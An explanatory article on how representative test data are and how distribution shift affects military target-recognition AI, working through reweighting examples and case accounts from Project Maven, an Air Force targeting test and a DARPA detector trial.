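# Representativeness of Test Data and Distribution Shift in Military AI Evaluation

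## What makes test data representative of the field?

Armed forces use recognition models to find and identify objects in sensor data, such as a tank in drone video or a missile launcher in a satellite image. A recognition model learns to do this from labelled examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Before a force relies on the model, testers run it on examples with known answers and count its mistakes. The resulting score indicates how well the model will perform in the field if the test examples resemble what it will encounter there. Test data that meet this condition are called representative.

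Test data often resemble field data poorly, for ordinary reasons. Collectors take test images in a particular place and season, with a particular sensor, of whatever vehicles they can get. The fighting may happen somewhere else, in a different season, against vehicles that nobody on the project had filmed. The *test distribution* is the mix of places, conditions, sensors and targets from which the test data came. The *operational distribution* is the mix that the system encounters in use. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it encounters in use.

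Three types of sensor supply most of the data. Optical sensors are cameras that record reflected light, so they need illumination and a clear view. Thermal infrared sensors record heat and work at night, but a vehicle with a cold engine looks different from one that has just parked. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends radio pulses from a moving platform and combines the echoes into an image of the ground, by day or night and through cloud. Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects and classifies objects of military interest in data from any of these sensors.

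### Building and scoring a model

To build a dataset, someone flies a sensor over vehicles or retrieves footage from earlier operations, and annotators label what each image shows. These labels become the ground truth, the answers that training and scoring treat as correct. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes how developers then clean the data, put them on common scales, sometimes add synthetic examples, and divide them, typically setting aside 10 to 30 percent for testing. Developers keep part of the remainder as validation data, which they use to compare versions of the model. An algorithm uses the rest to adjust the model's parameters, of which a vision model may have hundreds of millions, until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

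Testers hold some data back from training because a model with many parameters can fit the quirks of individual training images, a failure known as overfitting, and then do badly on new ones. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), in advice to Pentagon evaluators, distinguishes the error rate on the training examples from the out-of-sample error, which is the error rate over the whole distribution of data. No fixed set of samples can give the out-of-sample error exactly, so testers estimate it from examples not used in training. The estimate loses its value once developers start tuning the model against those examples. The laboratory therefore prefers that evaluators bring a fresh test set to each milestone, or take delivery of the model and keep the test data to themselves.

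Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct. Recall, which radar engineers call probability of detection, is the share of real targets that the model finds. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real targets, and an alert with no target behind it is a false alarm. Accuracy alone can be badly misleading. A Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a model that always predicts no terrorist attack, which would be 99.99999 percent accurate but useless. Recall alone can mislead too. In another of the guidebook's examples, a contract pays for catching every chemical attack, and the resulting detector may raise so many false alarms that no unit can use it. Precision also depends on how common targets are, so it can fall sharply in the field even if the model hasn't changed.

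Most models attach a confidence to each output, usually a number between 0 and 1, and users choose the level above which an output counts as an alert. Calibration is the agreement between that number and how often the model is right. Of all alerts with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 percent should be real targets. (Pentagon documents also use "calibrated trust" for an operator's trust in a system, which is a separate matter.)

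### More of the same collection

Suppose a team films ten vehicles at one training range for a week, cuts the video into 50,000 frames and sets a random fifth aside as test data. Nearly every test frame then closely resembles a training frame that shows the same vehicle on the same patch of ground a fraction of a second earlier. If the tank always stood on gravel and the truck on grass, the model can score well by telling gravel from grass. Such a cue, which separates the classes in the collected data but is not part of the target, is called a *shortcut*. The test cannot reveal that the model relies on the shortcut, because the test frames contain it too.

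A random split catches overfitting to individual images, but it makes the test data resemble the training data without making either resemble the field. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe the closed-world assumption, which developers often make, that training, test and run-time data come from the same distribution. If that assumption holds, the held-out score is a fair estimate of performance in use, but there is little reason to expect it to hold in war.

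MSTAR, the best-known public dataset in SAR recognition, shows that training and test data can differ very little even without a random split. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes its standard set-up, which covers ten types of military vehicle. The radar looked down at them at 17 degrees below the horizontal for the training images and 15 degrees for the test images, under otherwise similar imaging conditions. Harder set-ups move the test angle to 30 or 45 degrees. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) finds that recent methods score close to the ceiling on MSTAR, which is good evidence about their performance on those ten vehicle types under those conditions. However, the survey warns that the dataset's limited scale, imaging conditions and scene complexity may restrict how well it reflects real recognition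 problems.

### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

Write *x* for an input, such as an image, and *y* for its correct label.

In **covariate shift**, the inputs change but the correct label for a given input stays the same. For example, a model trained to recognise armoured vehicles on sand may be used over snow. The correct label for a tank is still "tank", but the pixels around it, and some of those on it, are different. Hodge and colleagues list several causes besides a change of region or weather, such as a failing sensor that blurs images or a data collection that left out conditions too dangerous or expensive to record. This last cause largely applies to military data in general.

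**Prevalence shift** changes the share of each class but not what each class looks like. Half of the test images might contain a missile launcher because the testers wanted many examples, while perhaps one in a thousand images of real countryside does. The machine learning literature also calls this label shift, prior probability shift or target shift, where "target" means the label, not a military target.

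**Concept shift** changes the correct label for the same input. For example, a building used as a school in March may be a brigade headquarters by June, with a roof that looks the same from above. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes concept shift as generally hard to adapt to, because the relation between input and label has changed in an unknown way. Old test images don't help because their labels are now wrong.

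A real deployment can involve all of these shifts at once. Distinguishing them is still useful because a tester can correct a score for covariate shift and, by a slightly different method, for prevalence shift, but needs new labels to correct it for concept shift.

### The error in use as a reweighted test error

Let *e(x)* be the probability that the model makes an error on input *x*. Let *p(x)* be the share of that input in the test distribution and *q(x)* its share in the operational distribution. Each error rate is then an average of *e(x)*, and the two averages differ only in their weights:

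error in the test = Σ p(x) · e(x)

error in use = Σ q(x) · e(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term of the second line by *p(x)* gives

error in use = Σ p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · e(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the test distribution, so a tester can estimate the error in use from the ordinary test results by counting each example *q(x)/p(x)* times instead of once. This works because *e(x)* is the same on both sides, since the model is frozen and the correct label for *x* does not change under covariate shift. Statisticians call the procedure importance weighting. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits the identity to a paper that Shimodaira published in 2000, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) still starts from it.

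Under prevalence shift, the weight depends only on the label, and each example counts *q(y)/p(y)* times (*Learning under Target Shift*, 2026). *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognizes 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94 percent accuracy, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86 percent. Both figures are correct for their samples, but Germany has roughly three dogs for every four cats, and at that ratio the accuracy is 90.7 percent. Both testers would have reached this figure if they had weighted their results to match that ratio. Under concept shift, no such weight exists for the old results, because *e(x)* itself has changed.

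### Desert and snow

Nobody knows *q(x)* for each image, so testers group images into conditions and weight the conditions. Suppose a model recognizes vehicles correctly in 90 percent of images from clear desert and 30 percent of images from snow. Its test set has 10,000 images, nearly all from a desert range, but the force using the model then deploys somewhere colder.

| Condition | Accuracy | Share of test | Share of field | Weight (field ÷ test) |
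|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear desert | 90% | 95% | 40% | 0.42 |
| Snow | 30% | 5% | 60% | 12 |

The same model has an accuracy of 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 30 = 87 percent on the test and 0.40 × 90 + 0.60 × 30 = 54 percent in the field.

A larger test set from the same sources would not have closed the 33-point gap between the test and field results. With 10,000 images, the 87 percent has a sampling error of about 0.7 percentage points either way at the usual 95 percent level. Quadrupling the set to 40,000 images would reduce that error to about 0.3 points. MIT Lincoln Laboratory explains that a larger sample reduces an estimate's variance, or random fluctuation, but only a more diverse sample, closer to the true distribution, reduces its bias.

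Reweighting helps. The model got 8,550 of the test's 9,500 desert images right and 150 of its 500 snow images. Counting each desert success 0.42 times and each snow success 12 times gives about 5,400 out of 10,000, or 54 percent. More than half of the estimate's weight now falls on the 500 snow images, so the margin of error grows from 0.7 to about 2.4 percentage points, but that increase is small compared with the 33-point error that reweighting removes.

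If the test contains no snow, the weight for snow becomes 0.60 divided by zero, which is undefined. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), which concerns medical data, gives the general condition that *p* must be above zero wherever *q* is above zero. In other words, every condition that occurs in use must also occur in the test. A model that scores 90 percent on a desert-only test could have any accuracy from 0 to 100 percent in snow. If snow makes up 60 percent of the field, the model's accuracy in use could be anywhere from 36 to 96 percent. Only snow images, or an assumption about how the model behaves in snow, can narrow that range.

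A handful of examples technically satisfies the condition but leaves the field estimate imprecise. If the 10,000 test images include 20 from snow, each of those 20 carries a weight of 300, and the margin of error on the field estimate grows to about 12 points either way. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2017) warns that a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the result in training, and *Stratified Learning* (2021) notes that weighting can reduce bias while greatly increasing variance.

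Grouping by condition also assumes that snow in the test is like snow in the field. If the testers photographed snow at noon under a blue sky and the operation runs at dusk in fog, even the 30 percent may be too optimistic. Wiesbrock proposes subdividing the conditions until the model is equally likely to fail on every example within a group, but concedes that testers with realistic resources can hardly ever do this systematically. He advises them to divide as finely as they can, because he considers a rough statistical model of the field better than none.

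### Representative of a stated use

A test set can only be representative of a stated use. The 87 percent figure would have been good for a force that spends 95 percent of its time in the desert. The test set is representative of that force's use and badly unrepresentative of the other force's, and nobody could tell this from the images alone.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) reports that in civil aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency treats data as representative when their sampling follows the distribution prescribed for the input space, so someone must prescribe that distribution first. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the case of self-driving cars to argue that the domain of deployment is part of any claim based on an evaluation, and that extending the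 claim beyond that domain requires new evidence. Pentagon policy similarly requires accreditation of models and their data "for a specific intended use", and the Department of Defense wants testers to check whether data cover the intended mission space and match it statistically. According to the guidebook, however, no official guidance on how to comply existed as of February 2025.

Military testing also involves more than scoring a model on a held-out dataset. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a briefing from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), separates tests of the model from operational tests, in which the whole system performs representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), on the US Air Force and Space Force, adds that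 representative personnel should operate the system in these tests. Operational tests come closer to the operational distribution than a dataset does, but they too sample the environment that planners expect.

Planners' expectations are the weak point, because nobody observes *q* in advance. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) infers *q* from limited observations and reports the mismatch between test and field as a range instead of a single figure. Even its deliberately simple example, with five two-way factors such as day or night and clear or adverse weather, requires estimating the frequencies of 32 combinations. One of its measures of mismatch is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the test and field shares. It runs from 0 for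 identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common.

For the desert and snow example, the distance is ½ × (0.55 + 0.55) = 0.55. Multiplying this by the 60-point difference between the model's accuracy in desert and in snow gives exactly the 33-point gap. Had the model scored 88 percent in snow, the same mismatch would have produced a gap of 1.1 points. To judge how well a test score predicts accuracy in the field, a tester therefore needs an estimate of the field mix and the model's accuracy in each condition. Unlabelled images from the theatre can help estimate the mix, and some methods try to estimate accuracy from them too, but measuring accuracy directly requires labelled examples from every condition that matters.

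## Which military recognition models tested well and then failed in use?

The military failures cited most often have no published test sets. The evidence consists of officers' remarks, journalists' interviews and a few percentages. The longest record concerns Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in April 2017 to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Much of that record comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose 2026 book *Project Maven* draws on hundreds of interviews.

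### Maven's first deployments

In December 2017, after six months of development, the Maven team fielded its first product, an algorithm for footage from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing the news site Defense One, reports that a week into combat trials the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. That figure became the public claim about the algorithm's performance.

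*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that the Maven team had models running in Somalia by the end of 2017, but the special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. A Maven contractor later helped them get some use out of it. During a live raid, a model detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

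The two accounts may both be correct. They may concern different places, since Trajectory Magazine puts the first deployment in the Middle East, while Maven's deputy chief, Lt. Col. Garry Floyd, said the following May that the first algorithm went to Africa Command. They may also measure different things. "Accuracy" in a press report could mean recall, whereas the share of detections that are wrong concerns precision. If a model finds 80 of the 100 vehicles in some footage but also marks 100 bushes and rocks as vehicles, its recall is 80 percent, yet 100 of its 180 detections, or 56 percent, are wrong. A press officer could truthfully report 80 percent accuracy even though most of the detections operators see are wrong.

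Some of the trouble came from differences between training and field data. According to C4ISRNET, Floyd said that a model trained in one region might make "a few silly mistakes at first" in another, such as mistaking a palm tree for a person. In Africa Command, staff retrained the algorithm six times in five days. An analyst who noticed an error could press a "train AI" button, which saved the video frames before and after the error. The team relabelled those frames, the developer retrained the model, and a new version reached the field in about a day.

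That is a sensible way to repair a mismatch, but it makes the 80 percent figure harder to interpret. Given the timing, the figure could have come from the same week of rapid retraining. If so, it measures a model already adjusted to one site's footage and is a poor guide to performance at the next site. Floyd expected Maven to need different algorithms for different parts of the world.

Other problems in Somalia had little to do with where the training data came from. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the algorithms integrated poorly with the older military systems on site. They also examined each frame of video separately, so the box around an object flickered as the model found it in one frame and missed it in the next. At 30 frames a second, a model that finds a vehicle in 80 percent of frames misses it in about six frames every second. If those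 misses are scattered, the box blinks constantly. A test that scores frames one at a time gives the same 80 percent whether the misses are scattered or all fall in one long gap, so it would not have shown how annoying the flicker was.

Manson said the models also picked up everything, which the analysts disliked too. Floyd described a slider that let operators set the minimum confidence for showing a detection. Some operators wanted a minimum of 80 percent, while others might go down to 20 percent, hoping to catch things a person would miss. Lowering the minimum adds false alarms even when conditions in the field match the training data, so the failure in Somalia was only partly due to distribution shift.

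### From the desert to the Philippines

The Philippines is a cleaner case. Manson told The Wire China that after the algorithms had become good enough in desert conditions, their accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower when the military used them in the Philippines. She said this was because the background was largely green and the objects were different.

The change to a green background is covariate shift, since a truck in front of trees is still a truck. The different objects are harder to categorize. They may have been types of truck that the model had never seen, in which case "truck" was still the correct label, or they may have belonged to none of the model's classes, in which case no label it could give was correct. Manson doesn't say how much of the fall in performance came from each cause. Reweighting the old results could not have predicted the fall, since a desert test contains no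 jungle images.

Data mismatch is still the best explanation available. The models worked tolerably in one environment and failed in another, and when Maven's scores collapsed again in Ukraine in 2022, retraining on local imagery raised them again. The size of the drop is unclear because Manson's account describes performance in the desert only as "good enough", with no score on the same measure, and does not define accuracy. The drones may also have flown at a different height or carried a different camera, in which case the terrain would be only part of the cause.

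Collecting images of the right targets doesn't guarantee that a model will work in use. In 2023 the military began a large effort to gather imagery of Chinese vessels, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, that a Maven algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer. On a small drone boat with a single camera, however, a splash of seawater on the lens could make the algorithm lose track of a ship. This is a mismatch between the collected images and the conditions at sea. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that accuracy is still not where anyone would want it, despite the enormous amount of data. She adds that the algorithms arrived late and were difficult to fit onto drones from several manufacturers. The late deliveries are an ordinary engineering problem rather than a mismatch in the data.

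### The 60, 84 and 30 percent figures

The most quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Air Force Times' account of that report, Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its rate drops below 30 percent in adverse conditions "such as bad weather or poor visibility".

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of the same Bloomberg reporting, attributes the 84 percent to analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It describes the weakness differently, saying that Maven's training data emphasise deserts and that its success rate drops in other environments, but does not give the size of the drop.

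Those two descriptions imply different remedies. Fog hides part of the target, so a model may do badly even after training on thousands of foggy images. If a tank is fully visible in front of a forest, training on more forest images should help a great deal. A score below 30 percent in bad weather could therefore mean that the images were hard, that the training set lacked bad-weather images, or both.

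Human scores on the same images would help distinguish these explanations. If the analysts also fell to around 30 percent in fog, the images would account for most of the difficulty. If they stayed near 84 percent, the images contained enough information and the model failed to use it. People do worse in fog too, but neither account gives the analysts' score in bad conditions. Setting Maven's 30 percent against the analysts' 84 percent therefore compares the model in bad conditions with people in average ones.

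The numbers are also getting old. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers the software platform that now displays Maven's detections alongside other intelligence. It says the platform has, by all accounts, improved dramatically since the corps' exercises of 2023 and 2024. However, the assessment of those exercises concerned staffing. It found that about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. That is a striking gain in productivity, but it doesn't measure how often the recognition models are right, and CSIS gives no newer accuracy figure. The 60 percent figure therefore shouldn't be quoted as Maven's accuracy today, though the platform's reported improvement doesn't show that the weakness in unfamiliar conditions has gone.

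### The missing human baseline

For a long time, Maven had no baseline for how accurately people did the same job as its algorithms. Manson told The Wire China that this was one reason the team struggled to work out how to test an algorithm's accuracy. The team also found it hard to tell whether the algorithms were better or worse than humans.

The team also objected that the comparison was not like for like, since an algorithm can scan far more territory than any group of analysts and pass on what it finds for a person to check. This objection has some merit. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

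Suppose an area contains 100 missile launchers, spread evenly, and analysts have time to search a tenth of it. If they find 84 percent of the launchers in that tenth, they find about eight. A model that searches the whole area and finds only 30 percent of the launchers finds 30. The model is more useful in this example, despite its lower detection rate, provided that the analysts have time to check its alerts. They probably won't have time if the 30 real launchers are mixed in with 5,000 false alarms.

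The objection is fair, but it is a reason to change the test rather than abandon it. A useful test would compare analysts working with the model to analysts working without it, over the same area and for the same number of hours. It would have to be repeated in jungle and in snow, because a model that saves analysts time in the desert may slow them down elsewhere.

### The Air Force test of 2021

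The most retold failure is probably that of an experimental target recognition program. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described it in remarks reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had performed well under perfect conditions, looking for a single surface-to-surface missile with a sensor that viewed the scene at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for multiple missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

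Its confidence, which stayed at 90 percent, worried him more. Anyone who trusted that number would expect about 10 mistakes in 100 outputs but get about 75.

Simpson blamed the training data, and the set-up supports him. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot cited by Defense One, calls an algorithm "brittle" if it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. She says brittleness arises when the training data contain too much from one type of sensor or viewpoint and too little from others. But at least three things changed in Simpson's example: the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles. Two options for each make eight combinations, and he described results for two of them. Readers cannot tell from his account whether the new angle caused most of the failure or whether the new sensor would have caused the same failure at the old angle.

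Later retellings have made it unclear whether the Air Force had put the program to use. Air Force Times writes that the program scored roughly 25 percent "in real conditions", which suggests that it was in use, while Defense One describes a test of an experimental program. The difference matters because tests are meant to expose such failures before anyone relies on a model. Simpson's account is good evidence that a change of sensor, angle and scene can severely reduce a recognition model's accuracy, but not that the Air Force fielded a bad model. Simpson did not see the result as a reason to stop developing such models.

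### The Marines and the tanks

Another popular story concerns a detector from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, tells it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), citing Phil Root, a DARPA official. Engineers spent several days training the detector to recognise people by having Marines walk around in front of it. They then put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one walked over disguised as a fir tree.

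Data mismatch easily explains this failure, since nothing in the training footage looked like a somersaulting Marine. But the Marines created the mismatch on purpose, so the case is better evidence of what an opponent can do than of what a change of place or season does. The account is also one official's recollection of a prototype trial, and it includes no figure for how well the detector had done on people who walked normally.

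An even more famous story may never have happened. In it, an army trains a neural network (a common type of recognition model) to find tanks hidden among trees. The network classifies the held-out photographs perfectly but fails on new ones. The photographer had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others in sunshine, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, could not trace any of them to an actual experiment, and concluded that it is probably a legend.

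The mechanism in the story is sound. A model could use weather as a shortcut, just as it could use gravel if every tank were photographed on gravel, and the held-out photographs would share the same pattern. The story is therefore a decent illustration, but it can't count as a case of a model that failed in use.

### Heat, batteries and radio links

Some field failures are unrelated to recognition. The US Army held its Project Convergence Capstone 6 exercise at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, from July 20 to 29, 2026. Shortly beforehand, Lt. Gen. Michael McCurry told Breaking Defense (2026) that the temperature there had reached 106 degrees Fahrenheit (41 degrees Celsius) and that this affects anything done with electronics and communications. The soldiers' lessons in DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) concern capability, reliability, weight and heat.

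The Wall Street Journal gave a harsher account, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval.az summarises. Servers overheated, and batteries ran down and would not recharge. Soldiers wrapped the antennas in their T-shirts, soaked in iced water. Heat forced a sergeant to land an Anduril drone early, and strong wind carried other drones behind rocky ridges, where operators lost contact with them.

The exercise is weak evidence about recognition in either direction, because the soldiers got no help from AI while flying the drones. The drones' overheating calls for better cooling, not more training images. The soldiers also flew them for less than half of their maximum endurance to save the batteries. The case loosely resembles the military AI failures in that equipment that looked good elsewhere disappointed in the field. The heat was not unusual, as the Journal points out that the United States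 has fought many of its wars in similar heat.

The February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is also an uncertain example of a recognition model failing in use, because former officials blamed outdated data about the site rather than a misread image.

### What anecdotes can show without a test set

Outsiders cannot check the Maven cases against the original data. The Department of Defense (2018) determined in December 2018 that information about Maven's training data, raw data sources and algorithm development was critical infrastructure security information, on the grounds that an adversary could use it to find the system's vulnerabilities. This worry is reasonable, because an adversary who knows the conditions in which a detector fails can use them to hide from it.

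The accounts of the Philippines and Simpson's test are anecdotes, but if accurate, they are enough to refute the claim that a model which scores well in one setting will do well in the next. They also show that performance can fall far enough to make a model useless.

Anecdotes are much worse at showing how often this happens. If a model slips from 80 percent to 76 after a move, the press is unlikely to report it and generals are unlikely to mention it in speeches. Success stories are also selective, since people remember the man in the bushes and forget the raids on which the software found nothing. The cases are less independent than they look, because the accounts of Somalia and the Philippines both come from Manson, and the 60, 84 and 30 percent figures come from Bloomberg, where she works.

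Even the clearest figures are imprecise when the number of test images is unpublished. If Simpson's 25 percent came from five correct answers on 20 images, the program's true accuracy on such images could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 49 percent. If it came from 2,000 images, the range would be about 23 to 27 percent. The Air Force could resolve this by publishing the number of images and what it counted as correct, without releasing the images themselves.

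## What changes when models trained on counterinsurgency footage face a peer military?

Maven's founders had a possible war with China in mind, but they trained their first models on footage of counterinsurgency, in which an army fights irregular groups that live among civilians. In 2017 American drones were already filming over Iraq, Afghanistan and Somalia, and Manson told The Wire China that anyone who wanted to run AI on combat video had to go there. The software might also save lives in those places. Footage was plentiful. CSIS notes that some drones recorded around the clock without anybody reviewing the results, and The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) reports that analysts sometimes got through as little as 4 percent of the footage.

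Manson told Hendrix that the work started in Somalia because a failure there would upset few people and because someone on the team knew a commander. Those are sensible reasons for choosing a trial site, but they have nothing to do with what a war against a peer, meaning a military with comparable weapons, would look like. The models had already been moved to a new subject once. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson says that they were first trained to recognise things like wedding cakes and bridal veils.

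### Two kinds of war

| Variable | Counterinsurgency footage | War against a peer | Main kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target classes | People, pickup trucks | Tanks, air defence launchers, warships | Prevalence, or classes the model lacks |
| Target condition | Mostly intact | Intact, wrecked or dug in | Covariate, or concept if wrecks need their own label |
| Density | A few people or vehicles | Anything from empty fields to packed columns | Prevalence, with some covariate |
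| Platform | Large drones circling for hours | Satellites and small drones | Covariate |
| Radio link | Mostly steady | Jammed, delayed or cut | Covariate |
| Civilians in view | Common | Many in cities, perhaps few at sea | Prevalence |

If tanks are rare in counterinsurgency data but common in a war against a peer military, a tester can correct for this prevalence shift by weighting the old test results, provided the old test included enough tanks. Weighting can't help a model identify an air defence launcher if it has no class for one.

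Damage to a target can cause covariate shift or concept shift, depending on the labels. If the only label is "tank", a tank with its turret blown off is still a tank, and the shift is covariate. But a targeting team wants to know whether the tank can still fight, so that nobody fires a missile at a wreck. Once the team adds the label "destroyed tank", the old label "tank" is wrong for the same picture. This is concept shift, and fixing it requires new labels. Digging a vehicle in so that only its turret shows is covariate shift, with or without camouflage.

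Vehicle density mostly affects precision. York's (2024) *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, in the Kyiv Independent, includes a satellite image of hundreds of Russian military vehicles near the town of Ivankiv on 27 February 2022. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. Suppose it makes those ten errors everywhere and finds 60 percent of real vehicles. In a square kilometre with 100 vehicles, 60 of its 70 alerts are right, or 86 percent. In 100 square kilometres of countryside with one vehicle per ten square kilometres, it finds six vehicles and raises 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 percent of its alerts are right. Tightly packed vehicles also hide parts of one another, which adds some covariate shift.

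Insurgents could do little about a large drone circling overhead, but a peer military can shoot it down. According to Kraus, Maven began training models on satellite photos in 2020, since satellites are harder to shoot down or jam. A truck has the same label in a satellite photo, but it looks smaller and the photo shows its roof. The model also gets a still image instead of minutes of drone video.

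Jamming can degrade the video, which is covariate shift again. If it cuts the link, the model has to run on the drone without an analyst to check its output, and no pictures come back for retraining. Ukrainian and Russian drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but Manson told The Wire China that planners don't expect this to work in an invasion of Taiwan.

Civilians appeared constantly in the older footage. An analyst once took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd who had walked into view just before a drone strike. *Point, click, destroy* says that when the team ran Maven on the same video feed, it found him in less than a second. (The review describes this as a test, although Manson's radio interview makes it sound like a live rescue.) A peer war could put more civilians in view, if it reaches a city, or fewer. Manson told Bateman she had heard it argued that in the Pacific, once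 commercial ships have had time to leave a declared combat zone, whatever remains is hostile, so a model that can detect ships without identifying them may be good enough. This would be a prevalence shift in the model's favour, but it depends on every civilian vessel having left, since a fishing boat that stayed behind would still be civilian.

Some of the drop in models' performance in a new war is unrelated to the enemy's strength. According to the review, the models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where they faced no enemy tanks. Manson's interviews about the Philippines did not include the Afghanistan figure.

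### Ukraine in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought several of these shifts at once. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which specialises in rapid deployment, helped set up a targeting cell in Europe to find Russian forces and pass their positions to Ukraine. The Verge reports that the corps was in Wiesbaden, Germany, before the invasion, while *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a deployment to Europe in the 48 hours after it.

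Maven's models failed almost immediately. They could not recognise tanks or other objects in the snow, or tell a working tank from one that had lost its turret, so the corps couldn't use them to assess battle damage. Manson puts the detection scores at 10 to 30 percent but doesn't define the measure. Neither the desert models nor the work done for the Philippines helped much.

The team pointed satellites at the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and sent the new images to the United States, where Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and other vendors retrained the models. Scores began to rise. Retraining may not explain all of the improvement, because *Point, click, destroy* also reports that the military cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine in 2021–22, and removing the worst models raises the average score even if the rest don't improve.

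It is unclear exactly how long the repair took. Manson told Bateman that the vendors retrained models "overnight", but she told The Wire China that the recovery "took time". Both can be true if one round of training took a night and the whole repair took many rounds. Manson doesn't give the day on which scores recovered or the level they reached. Kraus reports that by May, nine to fourteen weeks after the invasion, the corps had resolved some early technical difficulties and was frequently passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians. The models may have recovered well before then, since other technical difficulties could have delayed the sharing.

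A rough calculation shows that an overnight repair is possible but demanding. The review says that training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. At a minute per label, that is 167 hours of work, which 20 people could finish in a little over eight hours. Two dozen algorithms would need 4,000 hours, or a working week for 100 people. Adapting an existing model may take fewer images, but people still have to find and photograph the vehicles and check the labels. They also have to keep some labelled images out of training to test whether the new model is better.

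Even then, a test on held-back images of the column would mostly measure how well the model finds that column. The vehicles stood in a line on a road, so a model could use the road as a shortcut. Russian forces left the Kyiv region in early April and the snow melted, so by May the models were used in an easier season and a different battle. In York's summary of Bloomberg's 2024 figures, Maven's accuracy falls from 60 percent to 30 percent in snow. If that is right, the 2022 retraining helped a good deal but did not solve the problem that prompted it.

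The corps still passed along 70 targets on some days with Maven's help, and 267 on its busiest day. These counts are evidence that the software was useful to people who checked its detections, but they don't measure how many vehicles the models missed or how many false detections the analysts discarded.

### Photographing the Chinese navy

The maritime effort that began in 2023 tried to collect the data before a war. The work extended beyond surface ships to a submarine-hunting algorithm, but the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission. The Navy resisted at first, but the Maven team eventually got the data and added hundreds of thousands of inputs from sources such as port cameras, boat cameras, infrared systems and buoys. A defence official told Manson that, to get training data, "we're basically watching the [People's Liberation Army] all the time".

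As Manson understands it, the result is still the strongest collection of such images. It also made possible the destroyer demonstration that General Caine saw in the summer of 2025. She says the algorithms could sometimes recognise the destroyer, but does not give a recognition rate or a rate of false alarms on merchant ships.

The effort to put Maven's models on drones went badly. The Pentagon hoped to use them in Replicator, a programme for cheap drones that could help defend against China. But the drone makers thought their own vision software was good enough, although Manson understands that they had trained it on much less data. A test score for Maven's model is therefore little evidence of how well a drone will perform with its manufacturer's model.

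Sea spray remains a problem because some drone boats have only one camera. Training on more pictures taken through wet lenses might help when part of the ship is still visible, but no training helps when water hides the whole ship. A second camera might help in that case. If spray blocked each lens independently 10 percent of the time, a boat with two cameras would be blind only 1 percent of the time. The real gain would be smaller because a big wave wets both lenses.

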